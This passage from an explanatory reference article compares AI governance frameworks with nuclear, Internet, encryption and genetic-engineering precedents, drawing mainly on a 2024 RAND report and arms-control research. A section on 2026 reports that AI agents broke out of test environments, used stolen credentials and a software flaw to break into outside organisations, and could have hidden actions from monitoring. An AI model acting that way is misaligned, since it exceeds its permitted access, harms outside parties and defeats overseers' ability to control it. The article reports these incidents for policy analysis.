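# Frameworks that compare AI with several governance precedents

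## What does it mean to compare AI with several precedents at once?

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and informal norms through which governments, companies and researchers try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on it looks for lessons in how earlier technologies, industries or institutions have been governed. These earlier cases are called governance precedents, and common ones are nuclear power, the Internet and civil aviation. Since 2017, researchers have published comparison frameworks, which are studies that compare AI with several precedents on stated properties, or dimensions, such as cost or ease of monitoring. A framework's verdict is its conclusion about which precedent, or which part of one, AI policy should follow.

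### Rival precedents, rival policies

The studies respond to a practical problem, which is that people disagree about how to govern AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified before the US Senate and named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, discusses Altman's idea alongside two competing proposals. A joint statement that Mozilla published in 2023 called for openness and broad access as the way to make AI safe. Engineers built the Internet in roughly the same spirit, though the statement never mentions the Internet. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a moratorium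 on some AI research, much as biologists had once called for a halt to certain genetic experiments.

These proposals lead to different policies. An inspectorate needs the power to enter data centres and to hold back a dangerous model. Openness means publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), after which nobody can recall the copies. Under a moratorium there is no new model to inspect or publish. A government could use different approaches for different kinds of AI, but it cannot apply all three to the same system.

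### The precedents that recur

Several precedents recur in this literature. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors help enforce the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return keep access to civilian nuclear technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors to verify compliance.

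Other precedents come from science. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials debated whether to end a voluntary pause on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed that the work should resume under specific restrictions. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the state of climate science for governments and leaves policy decisions to them.

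The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for air travel that states write into their own law. US export controls on encryption are usually cited as a warning. For about two decades from the late 1970s, the American government classed encryption products as munitions and blocked foreign sales of strong ones unless they came with a spare key for authorised requests. A critical 1996 report from the National Research Council, followed by legislation and court cases, ended most of the controls within a few years.

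### What a second precedent adds

An argument from one precedent tends to become a list of similarities and a list of differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, contains both. AI resembles nuclear technology because it could transform societies, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, has strategic importance and is dual-use, which in Hatz's account means that it could bring vast benefits and great harm. It differs because it is software, private companies lead its development, it moves very fast and people disagree about its risks. Every entry may be correct, but the lists don't show how much weight each one should get.

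Adding the Internet to a comparison between AI and nuclear technology shows that some shared properties cannot justify choosing one governance model over another. Vermeer counts nuclear technology, the Internet and encryption as dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and military applications. Dual use in that sense is therefore no reason to prefer an atomic energy agency to the Internet's loose standards bodies. Anyone who wants the agency has to name a property that AI shares with nuclear technology but not with the Internet. One candidate is that people foresaw danger from the beginning. Vermeer points out that hardly anyone anticipated threats to human safety when the Internet was new, whereas such worries have accompanied AI since its inception. A critic can challenge this criterion directly, for instance by asking whether the worries are specific enough to build a treaty on.

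A comparison can also be useful where the match is bad, because the mismatch can prompt a search for a substitute. Nuclear inspectors track physical material, while AI development produces weights, code and user interfaces. According to Hatz, this mismatch led Sastry and colleagues (2024) to look for something physical further up the supply chain, and they settled on advanced chips, which few firms can make. The substitute is imperfect, since chips give off no radiation for a detector to find and leaked weights have no close nuclear equivalent.

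### The steps of a comparison

A comparison begins with a decision about what "AI" covers. Vermeer restricts the term to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code, and adds that even this is many technologies with different users and risks. The boundary matters because a model whose training requires a warehouse of scarce chips has at least something in common with a nuclear reactor, while a spam filter has almost nothing. The precedents need boundaries too. By "genetic engineering" Vermeer means recombinant DNA and the editing of human embryos, and he sets aside synthetic biology and its use in weapons. This definition allows him to classify the technology as not dual-use, which most specialists in biological weapons would find surprising.

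The next step is choosing which precedents to include. Vermeer chose four that differ from one another and that influential people already invoke. This suits a report meant to inform a current debate, but a precedent's popularity is weak evidence that it fits AI, and this approach leaves out precedents that have no advocate. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, partly corrects for this. Besides 35 institutions that writers on AI commonly cite, it lists 24 that they have mostly overlooked, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Even with a long list, history offers no direct counterfactuals, a warning Hatz relays from the philosopher Toby Ord. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the IAEA to see what would change.

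A framework can take its dimensions of comparison from the cases or from the problem. Vermeer took his from the cases, choosing characteristics that one or more of his four examples share, and he says that the list is not exhaustive. This approach can leave out properties peculiar to AI. His table has no row for the speed of AI progress, for example, which critics of the nuclear analogy often raise. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a Google DeepMind post about a white paper, Ho (2023) starts from the problem, asking first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions those require, and then which organisations could perform them. Ho treats analogies with ICAO, CERN and the IAEA as a useful start, but warns that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

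Each cell in a comparison table needs a date, because technologies and policies change. In Vermeer's table, the barriers to competing in Internet technology are "decreasing over time", and the entries for genetic engineering describe policy around the time of the Asilomar conference. AI's properties also change, and Hatz suspects that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can publish.

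Anyone comparing precedents then has to judge how well the governance of each one worked, and the answer depends on the standard they use. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up. That is a success compared with what Kennedy feared, but not if the goal was to eliminate the weapons.

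Vermeer defines governance failure as an outcome that is broadly considered adverse and results from a breach of existing controls. The definition fits the case of the Chinese scientist who violated his country's regulations by creating the first babies with edited genomes, which he announced in 2018. It fits encryption less well, because some of the worst damage came from engineers complying with the rules. To satisfy them, engineers wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and the weaknesses lingered for decades. Vermeer plainly regards the encryption episode as a failure, and he is surely right, but his definition would not cover the damage that compliance caused.

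The comparison ends with a verdict, which can be unconditional ("copy the IAEA"), conditional on AI turning out to have certain features, or negative. Hatz argues that finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This seems correct, provided the study explains why the policy would fail.

### Resemblance and success are separate questions

The precedent most like AI is not necessarily the one AI policy should copy. A toy table shows why. Its entries simplify facts from Vermeer's histories, and the choice of rows is deliberately crude.

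| | AI | Nuclear weapons technology | Encryption products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the end product digital? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did commercial demand come to drive development? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can private parties spread it freely? | Yes, if the model is open | No | Yes |
| *Matches with AI* | | *0 of 3* | *3 of 3* |
| *Did governance achieve its main aim?* | | *In large part* | *No* |

Governance failed for encryption, which matches AI on every row, and did rather well for nuclear technology, which matches on none. Copying the policy used for the closest match would therefore mean copying one that failed, and there is no assurance that the most successful policy would work on software.

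Using the table to guide policy requires knowing why each outcome happened. Vermeer attributes the success of nonproliferation to its focus on things inspectors could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. In Vermeer's account, the encryption controls failed because they tried to restrict algorithms and software, which spread anyway, and because companies losing sales abroad stopped accepting the government's case. If this explanation is right, AI's similarity to encryption suggests that controls on AI software may fail too, and the nuclear success applies to AI only to the extent that AI depends on something inspectors can count.

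The score also depends on which rows are chosen. Vermeer lists three similarities between AI and nuclear technology: both are dual-use, both demand a very high level of technology and expertise, and some people regard both as a catastrophic risk. If these replaced the three rows above, nuclear technology would match AI on all three. Encryption would match only on the first, since the barriers to developing it are low and the dangers of its spread are probably smaller. The change would reverse the ranking without any new facts about the technologies, and the bottom row, on whether governance worked, would stay the same.

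### Kinds of framework

A feature matrix lists precedents along one side and dimensions along the other, with a score or short description in each cell. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, written by Allen and Chan for the Belfer Center in 2017, is an early example and covers four military technologies. Vermeer also uses a table, but its yes-or-no entries would be hard to interpret without the short histories he puts around it. A matrix lets readers find the exact cell they dispute, but a one-word entry doesn't show how close the judgment was.

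Sets of case studies cover each history at greater length and look for patterns across them. Hatz distinguishes this kind of structured comparison from work on a single episode, such as Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed. Hatz covers Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who draw on past arms control to identify military uses of AI that states could limit. Judge and colleagues (2025) and Stein and colleagues (2024) belong to a newer group of studies on the domestic regulation of high-risk industries.

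Surveys of institutions compare organisations instead of technologies. Maas and Villalobos sort theirs into seven models, each defined by a function such as building scientific consensus or enforcing restrictions, and record each model's functions, common examples, neglected examples, proposals for AI and criticisms. The survey concentrates on new international bodies, mostly modelled on older ones. States can also regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law, or adapt existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos caution that governments have lately tended to prefer extending old arrangements to creating new ones, so a good match between AI and an existing agency does not show that anyone needs a new one modelled on it.

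Reviews of analogies compare AI with the widest range of things. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023), from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 descriptions of AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "weapon" and "the new electricity". Many of these, such as "alien", are not governance precedents. Maas declines to name a best analogy because he holds that it can only be more or less suitable for a given purpose, not wrong. He also observes that a proposal to copy the IAEA or CERN rests on a tacit claim about what AI is, which can shape policy before anyone has examined it.

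The last column of the table below lists different things depending on the kind of framework. It lists properties of technologies for Vermeer, jobs an institution might do for the surveys, and the goals of American policy for the Belfer study.

| Year | Work | Kind | Precedents | Dimensions or categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Belfer Center | Feature matrix | Nuclear, aerospace, cyber, biotechnology | US technological leadership; peaceful and commercial use; catastrophic risk |
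| 2022 | Scharre and Lamberth | Case-study set | Past arms control | Whether states want a limit; whether it is technically feasible, including verification (checking that parties comply) |
| 2023 | Institute for Law & AI, on institutions | Survey of institutions | 35 common examples, including the IPCC, ICAO and IAEA, and 24 neglected ones | Seven institutional models |
| 2023 | Ho | Survey of institutions | ICAO, CERN and IAEA as starting points | Benefits and risks to manage; functions required |
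| 2023 | Institute for Law & AI, on analogies | Review of analogies | 55 analogies | What AI is; how it works; how people relate to it; how they use it; its side effects |
| 2024 | Vermeer | Feature matrix with case histories | Nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption, genetic engineering | Security or safety risks; dual use; barriers to competing; controllable physical assets |
| 2024–25 | Stein and colleagues; Judge and colleagues | Case-study sets | High-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation | Risk management; oversight |

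## Why did RAND's 2024 report reach three verdicts instead of one?

Vermeer expects "AI" to cover several technologies with different costs and dangers, and he doubts that one precedent could suit them all. His August 2024 report for RAND therefore makes each recommendation conditional. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical resources that can be monitored, governments should borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses little risk, they should borrow from Internet governance. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, the governance of genetic engineering is a better guide, and the American encryption controls are a warning.

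The report doesn't forecast which condition will hold, so events can't easily prove it wrong. Readers can still check both the reasoning behind each verdict and Vermeer's claim about when a pause in AI research could succeed. Some AI developers did pause in the second half of 2026, which tests that claim.

### Four histories, three themes

Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people already want to apply parts of them to AI, but that reason holds for only three. Altman has proposed an agency, Mozilla has argued for openness, and the Future of Life Institute has called for a moratorium. Vermeer's opening chapter names nobody who wants to copy the fourth case, encryption controls. They serve as a warning, which is useful because the only other clear failure in the set is the gene-edited babies of 2018.

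Vermeer considers three themes in each history. The first is consensus on norms, meaning lasting agreement among the people who build, use and govern a technology about what is acceptable. The second is the difference between physical assets, such as uranium, and nonphysical ones, such as software and expertise. He sees a role for controls on nonphysical assets, such as classified information, but thinks they are often not enough and that effective governance mostly focuses on physical assets. The third is partnership between government and the private sector. He thinks the two cannot avoid dealing with each other over the most consequential technologies, so a scheme that plans for this is more likely to succeed.

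The United States first tried to monopolize nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave an American commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information, and barred it from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later, but American policymakers held on to the idea of sole ownership for years after it had become implausible. Vermeer suspects that seeking a monopoly on the most advanced AI might be just as unrealistic.

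States then built up a patchwork of treaties and supplier agreements in which private companies had little part. Vermeer calls the results mixed on the danger of nuclear war and on stockpiles. He sees three unequivocal successes: nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, few states have acquired them, and civilian nuclear power has spread without a nuclear war. Some of the successes had drawbacks. Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation but also produced much of the system that now restrains it.

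The American government paid for the Internet's early research, served as an early customer and then stepped back. The National Science Foundation, which ran the network's backbone in the 1980s, told its regional networks to find commercial customers. In 1995 it stopped funding the backbone and left the infrastructure to private firms. Engineers settled technical questions through open documents called Requests for Comments, and they still do. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case anyone could hope for from governance led by the private sector.

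Leaving internet standards to private bodies also reduced governments' control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private standards body, once refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully access communications. Vermeer declines to say whether governments should have kept more control. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote a 1980 book on the control of technology. The dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to see while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change.

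The history of encryption includes a success as well as a failure. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on cryptography. It also told a professional society of engineers that a planned symposium would break arms-export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA changed its approach and met with academics, who came to accept limited security review of their research as legitimate.

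That agreement lasted until banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. According to Vermeer, the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the determined users who most worried the security agencies could still get it, American firms lost market share, and the NSA lost trust that it has not regained.

Vermeer concludes from this that consensus is critical and that software is very hard to control. But the consensus collapsed in the same years that the software spread, so nobody can say whether controls on software would have lasted if the government had kept industry on its side. The years after 1979 suggest that they might have, for a while.

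Genetic engineering provides one example of success and one of failure. In the early 1970s, scientists feared that microorganisms carrying recombinant DNA might spread and cause cancer in people. They called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it until the Asilomar conference replaced it with rules. Even the Soviet delegation joined the agreement.

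The later episode began with CRISPR-Cas9, a precise gene-editing tool that researchers had developed by 2013. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on editing human embryos. A Chinese scientist went ahead anyway in 2018. Other researchers knew and did not stop him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A renewed call for a global moratorium split the field. Vermeer attributes the difference from Asilomar to the scope of each debate. Asilomar's participants came from a fairly small community and kept to technical safety questions, while embryo editing raised ethical questions, involved many more parties and attracted more commercial interest.

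### Four rows, seven characteristics

Vermeer condenses the histories into one table:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of Asilomar) |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

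AI has no column because its entries would depend on the system. Vermeer treats AI as extremely hard to develop when he compares it with nuclear technology, but in his scenario where AI is cheap but dangerous, he supposes that almost anyone could enter the field. Both descriptions can be accurate for different models, or for the same kind of model a few years apart.

The table is also thinner than the report's own summary, which names seven characteristics on which the technologies vary:

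- the resources needed to compete
- whether use is mainly public or private
- the security risks
- consensus on those risks
- physical assets that someone can control
- whether a community with shared interests can form
- whether public or private governance works best

The table has rows for three of the seven themes (resources, risks and physical assets) and for dual use, which isn't one of the seven. The other four themes have no row. Leaving out the last theme, which kind of governance works best, does no harm because it is a conclusion and not a property of a technology. Leaving out consensus matters much more, since it is Vermeer's first theme and his main explanation for why governance worked or didn't. He could fill in a consensus row from his own text, where he says that everyone agrees on the risks of nuclear technology, that agreement on encryption waned, and that agreement on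 genetic engineering is fragmenting.

Two of the entries look questionable. The "No" for dual use under genetic engineering holds only for the Asilomar period, according to a footnote, and other frameworks score biotechnology quite differently. The last row lists the Internet as having controllable physical assets and encryption as having none, though both run on computers and cables. Vermeer remarks that governments can probably always find some physical asset to control, as they did with the Internet. The two technologies differ in how much control the hardware gives governments, which a yes-or-no entry can't show. That row matters a great deal for AI, which also runs on hardware and ends up as software.

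### The three scenarios

In scenario 1, AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that can be monitored and controlled. Vermeer adds that its military and safety implications would have to matter a great deal to governments relative to its commercial benefits. Elements of nuclear governance might then be useful, including something like an "IAEA for AI". He wants such a body to assure other countries that they can share in the benefits without building their own AI industries, which is roughly the bargain that the NPT offered on civilian nuclear power.

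He says this would also require all parties, including adversaries, to agree that they need to reduce certain risks, and vague or speculative dangers probably won't persuade them. He concedes in a footnote that the scenario's characteristics could also describe automated vehicles, which don't seem to need international inspectors. So those characteristics alone cannot justify an agency like the IAEA. The case for one depends on how large the possible harm is and whether the main powers believe in it.

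Scenario 2 supposes AI development poses minimal risks. Governments could then treat it much as they treated the early Internet, by funding promising work that lacks commercial backing, protecting the public on issues such as privacy and bias, and otherwise leaving governance to private standards bodies. Those bodies would need to govern by consensus, and Vermeer doesn't assume the AI industry could form them. Elsewhere he asks advocates of openness to explain how their approach would handle international competition, which he thinks might be the greatest driver of risk from AI.

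In scenario 3, the barriers to developing AI are low and the risks are substantial. Vermeer uses the encryption controls to caution against the strict restrictions that a government would be tempted to impose. If people can build dangerous models on general-purpose computers, there may be no hardware worth controlling, and aggressive restrictions could bring national security into conflict with economic interests. He prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which trusted organisations help researchers turn their shared norms into guidelines. He suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSF and the National Academies for this role in the United States, and a body modelled on the World Health Organization internationally. He admits that consensus may prove impossible on some questions, especially ethical ones.

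The scenarios don't cover AI that is dangerous and very expensive to develop but requires nothing physical that an outsider can watch. This could happen if developers learned to spread training across many ordinary data centres. Scenario 1 doesn't apply because there is nothing to inspect, and scenario 3 doesn't apply because the barriers to development are high. The only controls left would be on people and knowledge, and Vermeer considers such controls necessary but imperfect for protecting nuclear secrets.

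### Giving AI a column

The missing AI column is easy to fill in once a scenario fixes its entries. The table below does this for scenarios 1 and 3 and counts how many of the four entries each precedent shares with AI. The AI columns and counts are this reference's own, not Vermeer's. Scenario 3 can be filled in only by assuming that AI is dual-use and that it runs on hardware too ordinary to control, both of which Vermeer leaves open. The Internet's entry, "decreasing over time", does not count as a match with either "Yes" or "No".

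| | AI in scenario 1 | AI in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | No |
| *Matches with nuclear technology* | *4 of 4* | *2 of 4* |
| *Matches with the Internet* | *2 of 4* | *1 of 4* |
| *Matches with encryption products* | *2 of 4* | *4 of 4* |
| *Matches with genetic engineering* | *2 of 4* | *2 of 4* |

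In scenario 1, nuclear technology matches AI on every row, and Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear governance. In scenario 3, encryption matches AI on every row, but he recommends borrowing from the governance of genetic engineering, which has no more matches than nuclear technology. Changing the disputed dual-use entry to "Yes" would give genetic engineering three matches, still fewer than encryption.

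The table alone can't have produced the scenario 3 verdict, because the closest match is again a policy that failed. To find an alternative, Vermeer has to look beyond the table for one of his other cases that relied on something besides control over objects. Asilomar is such a case, since a community of scientists restrained itself.

Vermeer's preferred model for scenario 3, Asilomar, comes from a field with two advantages that AI in that scenario would lack. He notes that genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or human subjects, and that strict laws govern work with them. An AI developer in scenario 3 would have no equivalent. He also says that genetic engineers broadly agreed the risks were real, while no similar agreement exists about AI. Asilomar may still be the best choice available, given how the encryption controls turned out, but the case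 for it is much weaker than the case for nuclear governance in scenario 1.

The result for scenario 3 is also sensitive, because changing one entry turns a clear best match into a three-way tie. If AI were cheap to develop but still depended on some controllable asset, such as a specialised chip, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering would each match it on three rows.

### Does an incident make a pause possible?

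Vermeer argues from the genetic engineering case that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. He cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for one, which even many of its signatories ignored. He allows that a serious incident might change this if it made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Even then, a pause might need trusted organisations to broker agreement and write it into guidelines.

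In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each reported that their models had broken into outside organisations during testing, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

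These were computer break-ins, and they produced nothing like the images of Hiroshima and Chernobyl that, in Vermeer's view, cemented public fear of nuclear technology. But they weaken his 2024 observation that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones, because there is now a real example of an AI agent getting out of a test environment and attacking a stranger's servers. How such an attack could grow into a global catastrophe is still much less clear.

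OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. The company acted partly because of the break-in and partly because of early signs that a coming model called Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities.

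In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the Internet. The pause lasted 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

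Vermeer's guess that an incident could change the outcome thus looks partly right. Developers ignored the call to pause in 2023, but in 2026 two of the leading ones stopped important work, somewhat to their own disadvantage. This was still not a moratorium like Asilomar's. The biologists all observed the same halt, and a conference that included outsiders set the terms for ending it. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone what to stop, what to repair and when to start again. Their competitors had no duty to join in, and the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described the contrast between two companies in August.

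A company can also pause one project without slowing down much overall. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week. The share going to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the decline because those models already used far more computing power, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The biologists of the 1970s also carried on with other experiments, but those did not necessarily advance the forbidden ones, whereas research on one AI model often helps with the next.

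The two OpenAI pauses, like Asilomar, had a narrow subject. The company had to isolate its test environments, restrict network access and improve its monitoring, and engineers can more or less agree on when such work is done. The pauses also resemble Asilomar in a way that Vermeer's table doesn't cover. Biologists in the 1970s feared that organisms might escape the laboratory and spread, and OpenAI was dealing with agents that had escaped their test environments. If the table had a row for containment, AI would match genetic engineering and not encryption. This gives Vermeer's scenario 3 verdict some support that he couldn't have had in 2024.

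The broader argument about slowing AI down looks more like the dispute over embryo editing. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace its development. Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls* lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among his supporters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred market-led safeguards, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the idea. Even Amodei rejected a moratorium in his November essay, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

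The US president rejected even a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the September essay, Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. The following Saturday he dismissed as a hoax the fear that a superintelligent AI might threaten humanity, and promised not to hinder the industry, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. Vermeer's condition on consensus therefore wasn't met. After the incidents, several heads of AI companies were more worried than the president, which is nearly the reverse of the encryption dispute, when officials wanted restrictions and companies resisted.

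Trusted organisations played a small part. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, and that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review was useful outside scrutiny of one company, but neither group is yet a body that turns the views of a whole field into common rules, the job Vermeer has in mind for the National Academies.

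Vermeer distinguishes moratoria that scientists adopt voluntarily from those that governments or legislatures impose. He studies the voluntary ones, so his evidence has little bearing on a pause imposed by law. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes bills to ban superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Casar's version would stop all training of models above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. Such a law could bind developers who disagree with it, but it would still need political agreement, and both bills were in committee in November.

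*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that month's midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, it is a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds that Congress needs to override a presidential veto.

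### Which scenario fits AI in late 2026?

The politicians and executives in these disputes disagree about the first row of Vermeer's table, and the report has no method for settling their disagreement. Trump called AI the next "Industrial Revolution, or Internet". He was talking about its economic size, but his policy of letting the industry grow under existing laws resembles the advice for scenario 2. Vermeer would offer that advice only if the risks were minimal, which is hard to argue after the summer's break-ins. It is harder to decide whether the break-ins are closer to scenario 1 or scenario 3.

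The evidence on barriers to entry is mixed. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. If he is right, the cost of entry keeps the field small but doesn't protect anyone's lead for long. The most capable models also depend on advanced chips, which governments can count and restrict, although Chinese developers found they could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. For now, the most advanced models fit scenario 1 better than scenario 3.

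A model could, however, move from one scenario to another overnight if its weights leaked. Scenario 1 requires AI to be expensive both to acquire and to use, and a leaked model costs almost nothing to acquire. Even if training it took a huge cluster of chips, anyone with a copy needs only enough hardware to run it. Anthropic delayed partly to protect its weights better, and Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

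## What does arms control history say about which technologies states can limit?

Vermeer would borrow from nuclear governance only if dangerous AI depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Even then, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may not know what they are computing, and a government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors. States have repeatedly faced both problems when trying to limit weapons.

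In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask what makes monitoring hard and when states agree to it anyway. They point out that almost every technology is dual-use in Vermeer's sense, including everything that modern arms control agreements limit, so the label can't explain why states have limited warships and missiles but not cyber weapons. They replace the yes-or-no label with two dimensions.

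### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing a technology's military or civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different and are developed and deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy armour and large guns. A lethal microbe is harder to classify because it may also have peaceful uses and can't be seen from a satellite.

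Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score higher than expensive ones with few. An important technology can still score low. Nuclear technology can destroy cities and power them, but it has few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but it has few civilian uses beyond avalanche control.

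Drones show how the two dimensions work together. Suppose two rival states agree to ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. If the two kinds look alike and are made in similar factories, satellite photographs won't reveal a violation, and each state will want inspectors inside the other's plants. Those inspectors might also learn how the factory builds power systems for commercial drones, where the weak points of other military drones lie, and which plants to bomb in a war. A government that intends to comply might therefore still refuse them entry.

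The table below gives the four combinations. The counts come from adding up the outcomes that Vaynman and Volpe record.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Best prospects: states need little inspection, and it would expose little. *Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes* | Modest prospects: inspection would expose a lot, but states can limit it or do without. *Agreements in 16 of 16 episodes* |
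| Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspection, but it exposes little else. *Agreements in 3 of 6 episodes* | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspection, and it exposes too much. *Agreement in 1 of 5 episodes* |

### The record of 29 episodes

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since the industrial revolution. Five of them, including rockets and drones, changed category over time, so the data contain 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe coded each episode from a historical case study and checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

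The two researchers rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. In the neutral cases, something else probably decided the outcome, as when the victors of a war imposed limits on the loser. The article reports no statistical test, and 23 out of 29 isn't a rate of successful predictions, because the researchers scored the technologies, described the outcomes and judged the fit themselves.

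States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, though three of those involved only limits on defeated powers. They reached one in four of the 11 episodes where the uses were hard to tell apart. Among the easy cases, integration affected the terms of an agreement but not whether there was one. When a technology was widely used, states tended to rely on their own intelligence services or restrict where inspectors could go.

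The dead zone contains only five cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biological technology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The table doesn't record that states considered limiting motor vehicles. The only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which fits the theory in that it provides no way to verify compliance.

Biology's placement is odd, however, because the table gives biological technology since 1953 the same scores as chemical technology (low distinguishability, few military uses and many civilian ones). Biology is in the dead zone, while chemistry is in the group where states can tolerate inspection, and the chemical weapons treaty does have intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets, which justifies where they put chemistry but would put biology in the same group. Perhaps microbes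 are so much harder to identify than chemicals that a two-level score can't capture the difference. Still, the chemical treaty shows that heavy civilian use doesn't always rule out inspection.

### Rockets, satellites and reactors

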